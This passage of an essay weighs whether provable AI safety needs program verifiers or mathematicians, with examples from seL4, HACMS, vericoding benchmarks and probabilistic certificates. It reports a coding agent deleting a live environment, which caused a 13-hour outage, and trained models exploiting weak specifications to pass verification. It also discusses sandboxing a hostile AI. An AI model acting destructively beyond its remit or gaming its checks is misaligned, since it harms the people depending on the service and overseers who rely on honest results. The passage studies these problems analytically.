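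How a programmer writes an assumption can also make a large difference. Another way to state that an array is sorted is that a[i] ≤ a[i + 1] for every valid i. This is mathematically equivalent, by an easy induction. But if the solver uses the pattern a[i], then applying the assumption to position 3 produces a[4], which matches the pattern and produces a[5], and so on. Solvers also don't normally do induction on their own, so Z3 would probably never derive a[3] ≤ a[90], and the programmer would have to prove that as a separate lemma. People who use these tools therefore learn to prefer the version with two positions.

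Because no method can decide all such problems, solvers rely on rules of thumb about what to try next. Incidental details such as variable names, the order of assumptions and the solver version can affect these choices. A proof that took two seconds may run past the time limit after someone renames a variable or adds a definition in another file. The programmer then has to work out whether the code is wrong or the search went badly, because the solver timed out without finding an error.

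Experienced users try to keep each problem small. They split long methods, state intermediate facts so the solver can work in shorter steps, and hide definitions that a proof does not need. They may also keep a project on one version of the solver. A large verified codebase becomes very hard to change without these practices, though they don't make the program more correct.

Lean proofs can also break when someone adds a lemma to the library. A general-purpose tactic such as `simp`, which simplifies a goal using thousands of lemmas, may then return a different result, and the next step in the proof may no longer apply. Baanen and colleagues describe a linter that guards against this by warning when a rigid tactic follows a flexible one. But the failure usually has a visible cause at a particular line, and it recurs whenever someone reruns the proof. Once Lean has built a proof, its kernel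 can recheck it without repeating the search.

### The two skill sets side by side

The table describes typical work in each group. Iris users, for example, verify programs but share several habits with people who formalize mathematics.

| | Formalizing mathematics | Verifying programs |
|---|---|---|
| What people prove | Theorems that mathematicians already know or want to know, in the most general useful form | That one particular program meets its specification for every allowed input |
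| Where definitions come from | The mathematical literature, which contributors rework to fit the library's hierarchy | The program, the language, the hardware and what users need; often nobody has written them down before |
| Typical shape of proof | Long chains of lemmas that use deep ideas and draw on many parts of the library | Very many shallow conditions about bounds, cases and memory, plus a few hard invariants |
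| Automation | Tactics and lemma search inside the proof assistant, and increasingly language models | SMT solvers for most conditions in Dafny, Verus and F*; mostly tactics in Iris |
| Maintenance | Shared definitions change and Lean releases new versions; maintainers keep everything in the library working | The code changes, so its proofs have to change; solver proofs may also fail after unrelated edits |
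| Usual training | A mathematics degree, then practice in Lean and comments from Mathlib reviewers | Computer science, especially programming languages, logic and systems, often followed by work on real software |

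## The view that program verifiers are needed most

Supporters of this view start from software that people already depend on. Ammann writes in her 2026 thesis that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months, and that checking has not kept pace. Her example is a trial in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. This example falls short of months of work in an hour, but the trend is clear enough.

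AI systems have also become good at finding mistakes in older code. In her call for cybersecurity proposals, Ammann reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it.

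An attacker needs only one usable mistake, so a defender has to remove them all. Proof, unlike testing, covers every input, so supporters of this view want more people who can write proofs about real programs. Such people are scarce. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) cites a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide.

### Verified code under attack

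Fisher and colleagues also provide the best field evidence for this view. DARPA's HACMS programme aimed to build vehicle software that remote attackers could not exploit. Its researchers worked on pairs of vehicles, developing their tools on an open one that everybody could study and then applying them to a restricted one. The aircraft team had a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots.

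The programme began by giving a red team of professional hackers six weeks with the original vehicles and all their source code. They found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

In the first of three 18-month phases, the aircraft team rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, partly in a new language, Ivory, that produces only memory-safe code. They then proved three properties of the whole system:

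- The software is memory-safe, so attacks that overrun a buffer cannot work.
- The quadcopter drops any message that is malformed or lacks authentication.
- Any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect at the motor controller.

The third property does not rule out jamming, which stops messages from arriving at all. The red team had another six weeks, again with all the source code, and could not break in.

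In the second phase, the team made the test harder by adding an unverified camera application running on Linux, since engineers can rarely replace all the software in a real system. It shared a computer with the verified code that talked to the ground station, and the seL4 kernel kept the two in separate partitions. This time the red team started with administrator access to the Linux partition. They destroyed the camera application during a flight but could not get out of the partition or disrupt the flight. Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter in a similar way, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

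In the third phase, the researchers added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other software to keep the helicopter inside a permitted area. Malware loaded by a maintenance worker or preinstalled on a camera could not make the helicopter leave that area.

These results are limited because the attackers had no physical access and the researchers assumed that the hardware was correct. Six weeks without a break-in is also much weaker evidence than a proof, since another team might have found a way in. Fisher and colleagues are not neutral, because DARPA, which ran the programme, is one of their affiliations, and Fisher has since become ARIA's chief executive.

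The verified compiler CompCert gives a second kind of evidence. In 2011 John Regehr reported that his random stress-testing tool had found 325 bugs in C compilers. The few in CompCert were in its front end, which nobody had verified yet, and in its model of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, the tool had found none of the errors in CompCert's verified middle section that it had found in every other compiler.

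### What seL4 cost

Proofs like these take a lot of work, and seL4 is the usual example. According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), the kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015) reports a proof of about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of C. Fisher and colleagues give 480,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of C, or 48 to one. They also list later proofs about access control, information flow between partitions and the compiled binary, which probably account for much of the difference.

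Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, and proving it correct took 11 more. The team spent another nine on tools for the proof. The total of 22 is somewhat below ARIA's figure of 27.

In return, they found many mistakes. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) counts 160 bugs in the C code, of which testing found 16 and verification found 144. The comparison may overstate the advantage of verification, because it doesn't account for how thoroughly the code was tested. But those 144 bugs were in a small kernel written by experts who knew they would have to prove it correct.

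Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why seL4 took so much more work than CompCert, which they say took three person-years. First, a compiler is correct if its output behaves like the program it was given, but nobody can say so briefly what a correct kernel does, so seL4 needed a much longer specification. Second, CompCert works in more than ten separate passes, each with its own proof, while the parts of a microkernel depend on one another. Both difficulties come from the design of the software, and a bigger library of mathematics would have done little to reduce them.

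### Where the money goes and what ARIA asks for

Quinn Dougherty, who works on using formal methods to contain AI systems, made a related argument in autumn 2025. Venture capital was flowing into formal methods, especially into start-ups that use Lean to prove mathematical theorems. He warned that this money would not improve AI security by default, and that people who care about AI security would have to apply the new proving tools to it themselves. He expected most of these companies to use mathematics for publicity in 2025 and then sell products for checking software in 2026. One company told him it only wanted to solve maths problems, but he considered it an exception.

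His worry could remain even if his prediction comes true, because a company that checks chip designs or financial software for paying customers may never touch the software that contains an AI agent. But the argument is about what people work on, and a team of Lean experts could choose to work on AI security. The argument therefore supports hiring people who understand security more than it supports hiring people who know Dafny or Verus.

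ARIA's cybersecurity call spends public money on the kind of target that Dougherty has in mind. Ammann names four areas of special interest:

- **Critical infrastructure:** components that operators can add to old systems without redesigning them, such as verified remote access, certificate checks and software updates.
- **Widely shared software:** operating systems, browsers, compilers, cryptographic libraries and other code whose failure would spread.
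- **The machines that run AI models:** protection for model weights, prompts and outputs, and separation between customers who share hardware.
- **Proof checkers:** proofs that a kernel accepts only valid proofs, because AI systems searching for proofs will find any flaw in the checker.

One example target is the boundary of an SSH server, a program that lets people log in to a computer remotely. The attacker has no account and may send any bytes. A team would have to verify the code that reads incoming packets, the encrypted transport layer, the login steps, and the server's handling of concurrent connections and operating-system signals.

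Another example is the control software for a private network built on WireGuard, an encrypted tunnel. Under the specification, only authorised devices can learn about and reach the machines that a policy allows. This must stay true whenever someone enrols a device, changes a key or revokes access, so the proof has the same form as one about a loop invariant. The team would assume that the tunnel is secure and that the service issuing identities is honest.

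ARIA wants teams that combine security and systems engineering with formal methods and AI-assisted engineering. It looks for evidence such as a record of delivering substantial systems software, sound judgement about what attackers will try, and depth in areas such as proof engineering, compilers or the semantics of programming languages. Ammann also asks for the discipline to choose the right threat model and the right boundary for the proof. A Mathlib contributor might well have the proof engineering skills, but people normally learn the rest through years of building and attacking software. Only the fourth area, which includes proofs about proof checkers, is close to mathematical logic.

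### What AI systems can already verify

The call cites a benchmark as evidence that AI is making such projects affordable. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Some came from existing benchmarks, and others from programming puzzles or the documentation of numerical libraries. The researchers used language models to translate many of them from one language to another, and 10,868 remained after quality checks.

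Nine off-the-shelf models were each given a specification and had to write both the code and the proof. If the checker rejected an answer, the model received the error messages and could try again, with up to five attempts on most tasks. It could also change its code to make the proof easier. A script rejected cheating, such as using `sorry` in Lean or assuming something false.

The nine models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if any model solved it. The best single model solved 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. On one set of tasks, Bursuc and colleagues also added a description in plain English, which made no significant difference.

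The success rates for Dafny, Verus and Lean don't measure the same thing, so they don't show that AI is three times as good at Dafny as at Lean. More than half of the Lean specifications come from one collection, FVAPPS, which has no Dafny or Verus version. Bursuc and colleagues left FVAPPS out of the 27% Lean rate because its specifications are weaker and allow trivial solutions. The models together solved 42% of its 4,006 tasks, and including them would raise the Lean rate to about 36%.

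The results also vary a great deal with the source of the tasks:

| Source of tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy documentation, simple version | 76% | 38% | 53% |
| NumPy documentation, as Hoare triples | 78% | 56% | 8% |
| DafnyBench (Dafny programs) | 72% | 35% | 34% |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 93% | 26% | 8% |
| Verina (Lean tasks) | 87% | 47% | 25% |
| BigNum (arithmetic on very large numbers) | 48% | 5% | 13% |
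| VerifiedCogen (Verus programs) | 96% | 78% | 44% |
| APPS (programming puzzles) | 83% | 39% | 39% |
| All of these | 82% | 44% | 27% |

A quarter of the Lean tasks counted here are in the second row. They rely on a new Lean feature for Hoare triples, which Bursuc and colleagues think the models had rarely seen. Without that row, the Lean rate would be about 33%. Lean and Verus are level on APPS and DafnyBench, which together supply nearly half of the Lean tasks, and Lean is ahead on two small sources. Dafny has the highest rate in every row.

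Even within a row, the tasks are not equally hard. Verus also requires a proof that sums fit in machine integers, while in Lean a solver does less of the proving. When the researchers inspected a sample of successful answers, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations. Bursuc and colleagues attribute Lean's low score mostly to training, because models have seen far more Lean mathematics than Lean programs. That supports the view that proving theorems and verifying code are different skills, at least in 2025 models.

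Bursuc and colleagues also measured progress on DafnyBench, an older and easier benchmark of 782 programs. In its original form, the model receives the code and the specification and only has to complete the proof. The best model of June 2024 solved 68%. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89% about a year later, and all the models together solved 96%. The often-quoted rise from 68% to 96% compares one model with a group, so the fairer comparison is 68% with 89%. That is still quick progress, though the tasks are small. Most tasks in the main benchmark have solutions under 100 lines long.

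A later thesis by one of the benchmark's co-authors, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), tested whether a model could do better without being changed. Tan gave it software that splits a Lean task into smaller goals, feeds back the checker's messages and repairs failed proofs. On a pilot set from the vericoding benchmark, the success rate rose from 46.2% to 69.2%. The pilot was small, and the percentages are consistent with only 13 tasks. On Verina, the method solved 7 of 42 tasks that the model had previously failed.

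Tan also trained open-source models to write verified Dafny, rewarding them when the verifier accepted their programs. Their success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models learned to exploit weak specifications. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the models make several attempts, the rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. These figures aren't comparable with the 82% for Dafny because the models and tasks were different.

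Large projects are much harder. Tan built Dalek-Bench from a project to verify a cryptographic library that the messaging service Signal uses, and he calls his first results on it weak. In *PROMISE*, Ahn, Yeo and colleagues (2026) worked on the proofs of seL4, which contain more than 100,000 lemmas and theorems. They report that earlier AI methods often proved fewer than 30% of the mid-level lemmas in projects of this kind. Their tool looks for past proofs that developed in a similar way, even if worded differently, and it beat the earlier methods by up to 26 percentage points. But their experiments used models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was years out of date by then, so the results are weak evidence of what the best models of 2026 could do with seL4.

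### Code as one part of a safe system

Critics of this view point out that a system can do harm even when none of its programs has a bug. Tan describes an incident in late 2025 in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro had access to a live system and decided to fix a routine problem by deleting and recreating the environment. An Amazon service was down for 13 hours. Proving the service's code correct would not have helped, because the code presumably did what the agent told it to do.

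Program verifiers can reply that software also decides what an agent may do. Cedar is Amazon's language for writing such permissions. It has a formal specification in Lean, which Amazon's engineers test rigorously against the working Rust version. Such a system can refuse a command to delete a live environment if someone has written a rule against it.

The HACMS results support a more general reply, that verifying an AI system's sandbox would avoid the very hard problem of proving things about its neural network. The red team with administrator access to Linux was in roughly the position of a hostile AI system in a sandbox. seL4's guarantee did not depend on what was running in the partition, so nobody had to prove anything about the attackers.

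I think this reply works for containment but not for everything that provable safety requires. The partition worked because the flight software didn't need anything from the camera application. But people want AI systems to send out advice, designs and commands, and judging the effects of those takes a world model, as in the drug-design example. The geofence needed at least a simple model of where the helicopter was. ARIA's tooling teams want to model far richer systems, which mix software with continuous physical processes, chance, and uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. The record of verified software offers little evidence that program verifiers could write those models.

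### The size of verified components

Verified components have also been small. According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems*, seL4 leaves complicated parts such as memory management outside the kernel, and the proof does not cover them. Fisher and colleagues judged in 2017 that proof assistants could handle programs of around 100,000 lines at most, and only with PhD-level expertise. The quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, but the team proved only memory safety and a few other properties, far less than the full correctness proved for seL4.

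Fisher and colleagues reply that most software does not need verifying. They argue that engineers should verify the parts that protect the rest, as seL4 protected the flight software from Linux, and compare this to strengthening an old building's foundations against earthquakes. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) likewise recommends verifying the contracts of selected modules instead of whole applications. ARIA's targets fit this approach because many systems depend on each one.

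Property-based tests, which check a stated property on many automatically generated inputs, are an alternative to proof for the remaining code. Dougherty reckons that they give 80% of the value of a proof for 20% of the effort. His figures are a rule of thumb, not a measurement, but they suggest keeping full proofs for code that determined attackers will study.

AI-written code may be easier to verify than existing code. Fisher and colleagues advise never verifying existing code, because the verifier has to work out what the original programmers intended and cannot choose a design that suits the proof. An AI system writing a new component can produce the code and the proof together, as the models did in the vericoding benchmark. This helps less with the old systems that most critical infrastructure runs on, which is presumably why ARIA is interested in parts that operators can add to them.

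### Whether AI will do this work first

The vericoding results can also count against this view. If AI systems already solve most short Dafny tasks, program verification may be the first of these skills that employers no longer need to hire for. A similar expectation led ARIA to cancel its machine-learning grant.

Specializing in formalizing mathematics does not protect people from automation, since AI systems now write millions of lines of proof there. Once AI can write proofs easily, much of the work left for people in software verification is on ARIA's list of skills: deciding what an attacker can do, where the proof should stop and which claims would matter in use. The weak results on Dalek-Bench suggest that people will also have to organise large proofs for some time, but I would not rely on that for more than a year or two, given how quickly scores on small tasks have risen.

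In its budget, ARIA expects a typical team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each eight-week cycle. Over seven cycles that is up to £1.4m, or roughly half of a grant. On those assumptions, verifying important software takes a few people with excellent judgement about security, and far fewer who can only write proofs.

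## The view that mathematicians are needed most

People who want provable safety want guarantees for power grids, vehicles and clinical trials. These depend on weather, drivers and patients, whose behavior no programmer specified. Supporters of this view argue that describing such an environment is the hardest part of the guarantee. Its quantities change continuously and partly at random, and nobody knows all the rules they follow, so a guarantee has to rest on probability, analysis and the theory of dynamical systems. Mathematicians study these subjects for years, while many programmers stop after a first course.

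Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI development to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges that engineers built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once civil engineering had a deeper theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. On this view, AI developers are like those early engineers, because they test their systems without a theory that predicts when the systems will fail.

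### What ARIA's theory area asks for

ARIA set out the mathematics it wanted in a call for proposals in April 2024. People and AI systems would jointly write a probabilistic description of the part of the world that matters for a task, including what an AI system can observe and do there. Because nobody can be sure that a single model is right, the description would specify a class of models. An AI system would count as correct if, in every model in the class, the probability of harm stayed below the limit society had chosen.

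This approach combines two kinds of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty is the kind people express as probabilities, such as a 30% chance of rain. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is the kind nobody can assign a probability to. Dalrymple and colleagues point out, for example, that people might drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them. A failure rate from a million miles of earlier driving would then no longer apply.

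ARIA suggests credal sets as a simple way to handle both kinds. A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions, so any mixture of two members is also a member. Suppose engineers know only that a pump fails on any given day with a probability between 1% and 3%, independently of other days. Over ten days, the chance of at least one failure is between 9.6% and 26%. A specification that allows a failure chance of up to 30% therefore holds for every distribution in the set. A limit of 20% would be exceeded for some of them, although the specification would hold if the engineers assumed the midpoint of 2%.

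The call lists more than twenty kinds of model that the language should cover if possible, including differential equations, Markov chains, games with many players, and large language models, which ARIA treats as a type of probabilistic program. The researchers who use these models form separate groups that don't know each other's abstractions, and ARIA regards this as part of the problem to solve.

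Ammann's 2026 thesis extends this ambition to a language whose state spaces need not be finite, discrete or even finite-dimensional. The only restriction is that they be σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact pieces cover the whole space. The real line qualifies because the intervals from −n to n cover it. The temperature in a room is harder to handle, because it has a value at every point and so takes infinitely many numbers to describe. The usual space for such temperature fields is not σ-compact under its ordinary distance, but it is under a weaker notion of closeness. An analyst is needed to decide which notion the language will use and prove that the rest of the theory still holds under that choice.

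Ammann bets that category theory can provide a common language for all these models. Category theory studies objects, the arrows between them, and how arrows combine. Electronic circuits, Petri nets (which track tokens moving between places, as in a queue) and string diagrams are all diagrams in this sense. Such a language would let someone connect a model of an epidemic to a model of hospital supplies, even if different specialists had written them. Ammann compares the goal with the relational model of data that Edgar Codd published in 1970, which became the basis of the SQL database industry.

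### Joining models together

*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, by Capucci and Myers (2026), who both have ARIA grants, is an example of this work. They start from assume-guarantee reasoning, a method that Amir Pnueli devised for checking large systems piece by piece. Each component has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs, which holds as long as the assumption does.

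Capucci and Myers apply this to Moore machines. A Moore machine has a state, an output that depends only on the state, and a rule that gives the next state from the present state and an input. Take a water tank that each minute releases half its contents and receives a litres. If it holds s litres now, it releases s/2 and will hold s/2 + a. Suppose the tank is safe as long as it holds at most 100 litres. A certificate for the tank consists of two facts:

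- If s is at most 100 and the inflow a is at most 50, then s/2 + a is at most 100.
- If s is at most 100, then the outflow s/2 is at most 50.

If the tank drains into an identical one below it, the upper tank's guarantee of an outflow of at most 50 matches the lower tank's assumption about its inflow. Both tanks therefore stay safe whenever the inflow at the top is at most 50. For a chain of a thousand tanks, an engineer would only have to check that each tank's guarantee implies the next tank's assumption.

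Nothing so far needs category theory. Capucci and Myers observe that the two facts in the certificate, one about the next state and one about the output, have the same form as the two functions that define the machine. A certified machine is therefore a Moore machine whose sets of states, inputs and outputs each carry a condition such as "at most 100". The wiring between machines has the same form. The rule for joining certificates then follows from the rule for joining machines, and it also covers machines whose next state is random. Capucci and Myers also prove that if a simpler system simulates a detailed one in a precise sense, a certificate for the simpler system yields one for the detailed system.

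Systems that change continuously need a different construction, which uses Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function is zero at the state where the system should settle and positive elsewhere, a little like energy. Suppose a quantity x changes at the rate −x + a, where a is an outside disturbance, and take x² as the function. It changes at the rate 2x(−x + a), which is at most a² − x², because the difference is (x − a)². So x² falls whenever x is larger in size than a. This shows, without solving the differential equation, that the disturbance cannot push x far beyond the size of a.

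Systems joined in sequence keep this property if the inequalities leave enough slack. Feedback loops are more dangerous. A microphone and a loudspeaker that each work well alone can howl when the microphone picks up the loudspeaker's sound. Capucci and Myers present only the algebra of such certificates and leave practical tools for later. They also plan to cover random systems with supermartingale certificates.

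### A certificate from start to finish

A certificate is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and whose existence implies a desired property. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, by Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), describes supermartingale certificates as the probabilistic counterparts of Lyapunov functions and loop invariants. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never higher than its current value.

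Suppose a system has a risk level x that starts at 1. At each step x is multiplied by 0.5 or 1.4, with equal chance, and the system becomes unsafe if x ever reaches 100. Over many steps x usually falls, because one step up and one step down together multiply it by 0.7. But in about one run in 16,000, the first fourteen steps all go up and take x to 111, and x can reach 100 in infinitely many other ways. The task is to bound the chance that it ever does.

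The certificate is the function B(x) = (x/100)^1.3, which equals 1 at the danger level and about 0.0025 at the start. The proof has four steps.

1. **The expected value of B never rises.** A step down multiplies B by 0.5^1.3, or about 0.406, and a step up multiplies it by 1.4^1.3, or about 1.549. The average factor is about 0.977, which is below 1.
2. **Stopping at the danger level preserves this.** Let Yₙ be the value of B after n steps, except that it stays fixed once x has reached 100. A fixed value does not rise, and by step 1 the value does not rise on average before then. So the expected value of Yₙ is at most the starting value, 0.0025.
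3. **The expected value of Yₙ limits the probability.** Yₙ is never negative, and it is at least 1 in every run that has reached 100 by step n. Its expected value is therefore at least the probability of such a run.
4. **The bound holds for ever.** Steps 2 and 3 give the same bound of about 0.25% for every n. Runs that have reached 100 by step n have also reached it by step n + 1, so these events grow, and their probabilities converge to the probability of ever reaching 100. That probability is also at most about 0.25%.

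Steps 2 to 4 work for any non-negative supermartingale and together prove Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) compares it with Markov's inequality, which bounds the chance of a high value at one chosen time. Ville's inequality puts the same bound on the chance that a high value ever occurs. On paper the proof takes a few lines, as in an appendix to *SCARCE* (2026).

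Choosing the exponent takes some searching. An exponent of 1 gives an average factor of 0.95 and a bound of 1%. With an exponent of 2, the average factor is 1.105 and the proof fails at step 1. An exponent of 1.46 still works and gives a bound of about 0.12%. A more exact calculation puts the true probability between 0.07% and 0.12%, so even the 0.25% bound is not very loose.

### Which parts of the proof need which skill

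| What someone has to establish | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| An endless run of random steps is a well-defined object, so that "ever reaches 100" has a probability | Measure theory, of the kind in Mathlib |
| The average factor is at most 1 | Exact arithmetic, which a computer can check |
| Ville's inequality | Martingale theory, of the kind in Mathlib |
| The running program behaves like the controller in the model | Program verification |
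| The real factors are 0.5 and 1.4, with equal chances | Measurement |

A computer's value for 1.4^1.3 is rounded, so it is not a proof. Comparing whole powers avoids this problem. Since 0.407¹⁰ is greater than 0.5¹³, 0.5^1.3 is below 0.407. Since 1.55¹⁰ is greater than 1.4¹³, 1.4^1.3 is below 1.55. The average is therefore below 0.98, and a kernel can check both comparisons using only whole numbers.

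The program matters because a real system's factors depend partly on its controller. A bad step might raise the risk by only 40% because software throttles a machine in time. Someone then has to prove that, for every possible sensor reading, the software sends the command before the deadline after every bad step. If the program also stores x, each product has a rounding error of about one part in 10¹⁶. The average factor leaves room for an error of more than 1%, so the certificate still holds once someone has proved that the rounding error is this small. If a program makes the random choices itself, its random number generator also needs a proof, like those in SampCert, a collection of verified samplers in Lean.

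Mathematicians have to prove Ville's inequality only once, and anyone can then apply it to any system. The arithmetic, program and measurements have to be redone for each new system. This weakens the case for hiring many mathematicians, at least for certificates of a familiar type. ARIA's theory area is a better argument for hiring them, because nobody has yet settled on the general theorems for many of the systems it lists.

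### When the model is wrong

Suppose the upward factor is really 1.7. Since 1.7^1.3 is about 1.99, the expected value of B rises by about 20% at each step, and the argument fails. The actual chance of reaching 100 is between 10% and 13%, at least 40 times the certified figure. Lean would still accept the proof, because every step is correct. The error is in the number 1.4, which a person measured or guessed.

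Mathematics can make the proof more tolerant of such errors. The certificate above works for any upward factor up to about 1.43, even if the factor varies from step to step, as long as the two directions stay equally likely. So it already covers a class of models, as ARIA's definition of correctness requires. An exponent of 0.43 covers factors up to 1.7 but weakens the bound to about 14%. Engineers who know less about the system have to accept a weaker guarantee, and only better data would let them claim a stronger one.

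Critics of this view mainly object that whether a model fits the world is an empirical question, so the decisive skills may belong to the engineers and scientists who take measurements. The history of bridge building supports them, because the theory that made bridges safer relied on tests of iron and steel. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) describes a warehouse delivery robot that trains mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. Delgrange proposes that the system keep estimating how far its model differs from the real environment, and treat a route as uncertified when it has too little data about it.

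Giacobbe and colleagues show how mathematics can help with the empirical question too. They monitor a certificate with a betting game while the system runs. In their example, a robot moves towards a target and, according to the model, slips backwards in a quarter of its steps. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. With the largest stake, it multiplies its wealth by 1.75 after each slip and by 0.75 after each step forward. If the model is right, the average multiplier is 1, so the wealth is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%.

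Suppose the robot reaches a slope where it slips half the time. The monitor's wealth then grows by about 15% in a typical step and passes 20 after about 22 steps, when the monitor raises the alarm. The false alarm rate stays below 5% however long the robot runs. This guarantee covers only false alarms, and Giacobbe and colleagues rely on experiments to show that the monitor catches real violations. The alarm also comes only after the robot has spent some time on the slope, which may be too late for a system whose first failure would be a disaster.

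### What the libraries now contain

Much of the mathematics behind the worked example is now in Mathlib. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) describes one of its foundations, the Markov kernel, which assigns a probability distribution over outcomes to each starting state. In Degenne's toy example, good weather follows a good day with probability 0.8 and a bad day with probability 0.4. Applying the kernel twice gives the probability of good weather two days after a good day, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. The risk process is also a kernel. From state x, it puts half the probability on 0.5x and half on 1.4x.

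For continuous states, a kernel must also satisfy a measurability condition, so that integrals over it make sense. Degenne's formalization of kernels and their main properties takes up about 10,000 lines. Some of the effort goes into details that a paper proof would skip. For example, Lean gives ((a, b), c) and (a, (b, c)) different types, so even the associativity of some operations needs explicit conversions.

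The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem turns a sequence of kernels, each describing one step of a random process, into a probability distribution over infinite runs. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (2025) presents a formal proof that began as an internship project. Ying and Degenne had already added martingales to mathlib in about 9,200 lines, as reported in *A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib* (2022).

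In December 2025, Mathlib's file on optional stopping, the idea behind step 2, had most of what is needed to prove Ville's inequality but did not include the inequality itself. The file's theorems are about submartingales, whose expected value never falls. To get from these to the inequality, a user can apply optional stopping to the negative of the supermartingale and then take a limit. This would be a modest exercise for an experienced Mathlib contributor but probably a serious obstacle for someone who had only used Dafny.

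Mathlib's generality sometimes gets in the way. Marion and Degenne (2025) discussed on the community's chat server how to extend a related theorem from martingales to submartingales and then to continuous time. A submartingale's expected value never falls and a martingale's stays constant, so Marion suggested proving the more general versions first and deducing the one for martingales from them. Degenne replied that this would not work because a martingale in Mathlib can take values in a space with no order, where "never falls" has no meaning.

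Work on continuous time has moved quickly. In *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean*, Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues (2025) construct the random motion that underlies most models of continuous noise. *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion* (2026) builds on their code to develop the calculus that stochastic differential equations require. AI systems now also help move results between proof assistants. Claude translated Mathlib's file on optional stopping for *Fair Games Theorem*, an entry in Isabelle's archive of proofs, and a person then polished the result.

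*Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) describes a control theory library that the two have started. It includes the small-gain theorem, which explains the howling loudspeaker. Suppose the amplifier and loudspeaker at most double the size of a signal, and the microphone picks up at most 0.3 of the sound. Each disturbance then returns at no more than 60% of its size, then 36%, and so on, so the total is at most 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the original. If the microphone picks up 0.6, the product of the gains is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the theorem does not guarantee a bound. The usual version assumes that the loop's equations have exactly one solution. Doll and Shames dropped this assumption, which also simplified the formal proof.

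They state Lyapunov stability with filters, the collections of "large" sets that Mathlib uses for limits. A filter is stable if, for every set S in it, there is a set S′ in it such that a system that starts in S′ stays in S. For the filter of sets around a point, this is the textbook definition. For the filter of sets around a whole region, it covers systems that should stay near that region. Their proof doesn't assume that the system moves continuously, so it also applies to systems that jump, such as a controller that switches modes. The definition is the clearest evidence that habits from Mathlib are useful for world models, since it came from the same search for generality that contributors practise on ordinary mathematics.

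Rocq is an alternative to Lean. *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* (2026) proves a version of Lyapunov's theorem in Rocq and applies it to estimating the tilt of a device. An existing Rocq library contained nearly all the mathematical analysis the proof needed. The only missing part was a minor extension of a standard theorem from numbers to vectors.

In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) also uses Lean to prove that Q-learning, a classic method by which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, converges with probability 1. Zhang proves the same for a related algorithm. The proof uses the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, a result about processes that are almost supermartingales, because Mathlib could not yet easily support the approach through differential equations. Zhang's result does not cover the neural networks now used in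 most reinforcement learning.

Most of this is textbook material, but ARIA's list also includes games, systems that observe the world only partially, and systems that switch modes at random, and these would need a good deal more. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) applies Lean to system identification, the branch of control theory that fits models to data, which is a little closer to the empirical question. But a theorem about fitting still depends on assumptions about the data, such as the kind of noise in it, and someone has to check them against the real system.

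### Researchers who already verify physical and random systems

The second objection is that two groups of verification researchers have done this work for decades, mostly without Mathlib. One group studies hybrid systems, in which a program makes discrete decisions and a physical process changes continuously between those decisions.

A standard example is a car that must stop before an obstacle. Let d be the distance in metres, v the speed in metres per second, and b the speed lost per second of braking. The car can stop in time if v² is at most 2bd. While it brakes, v² and 2bd both fall at the rate 2bv, so if the condition holds when braking starts, it holds until the car stops. The condition is a loop invariant for a physical process, and the proof again does not require solving the equations of motion.

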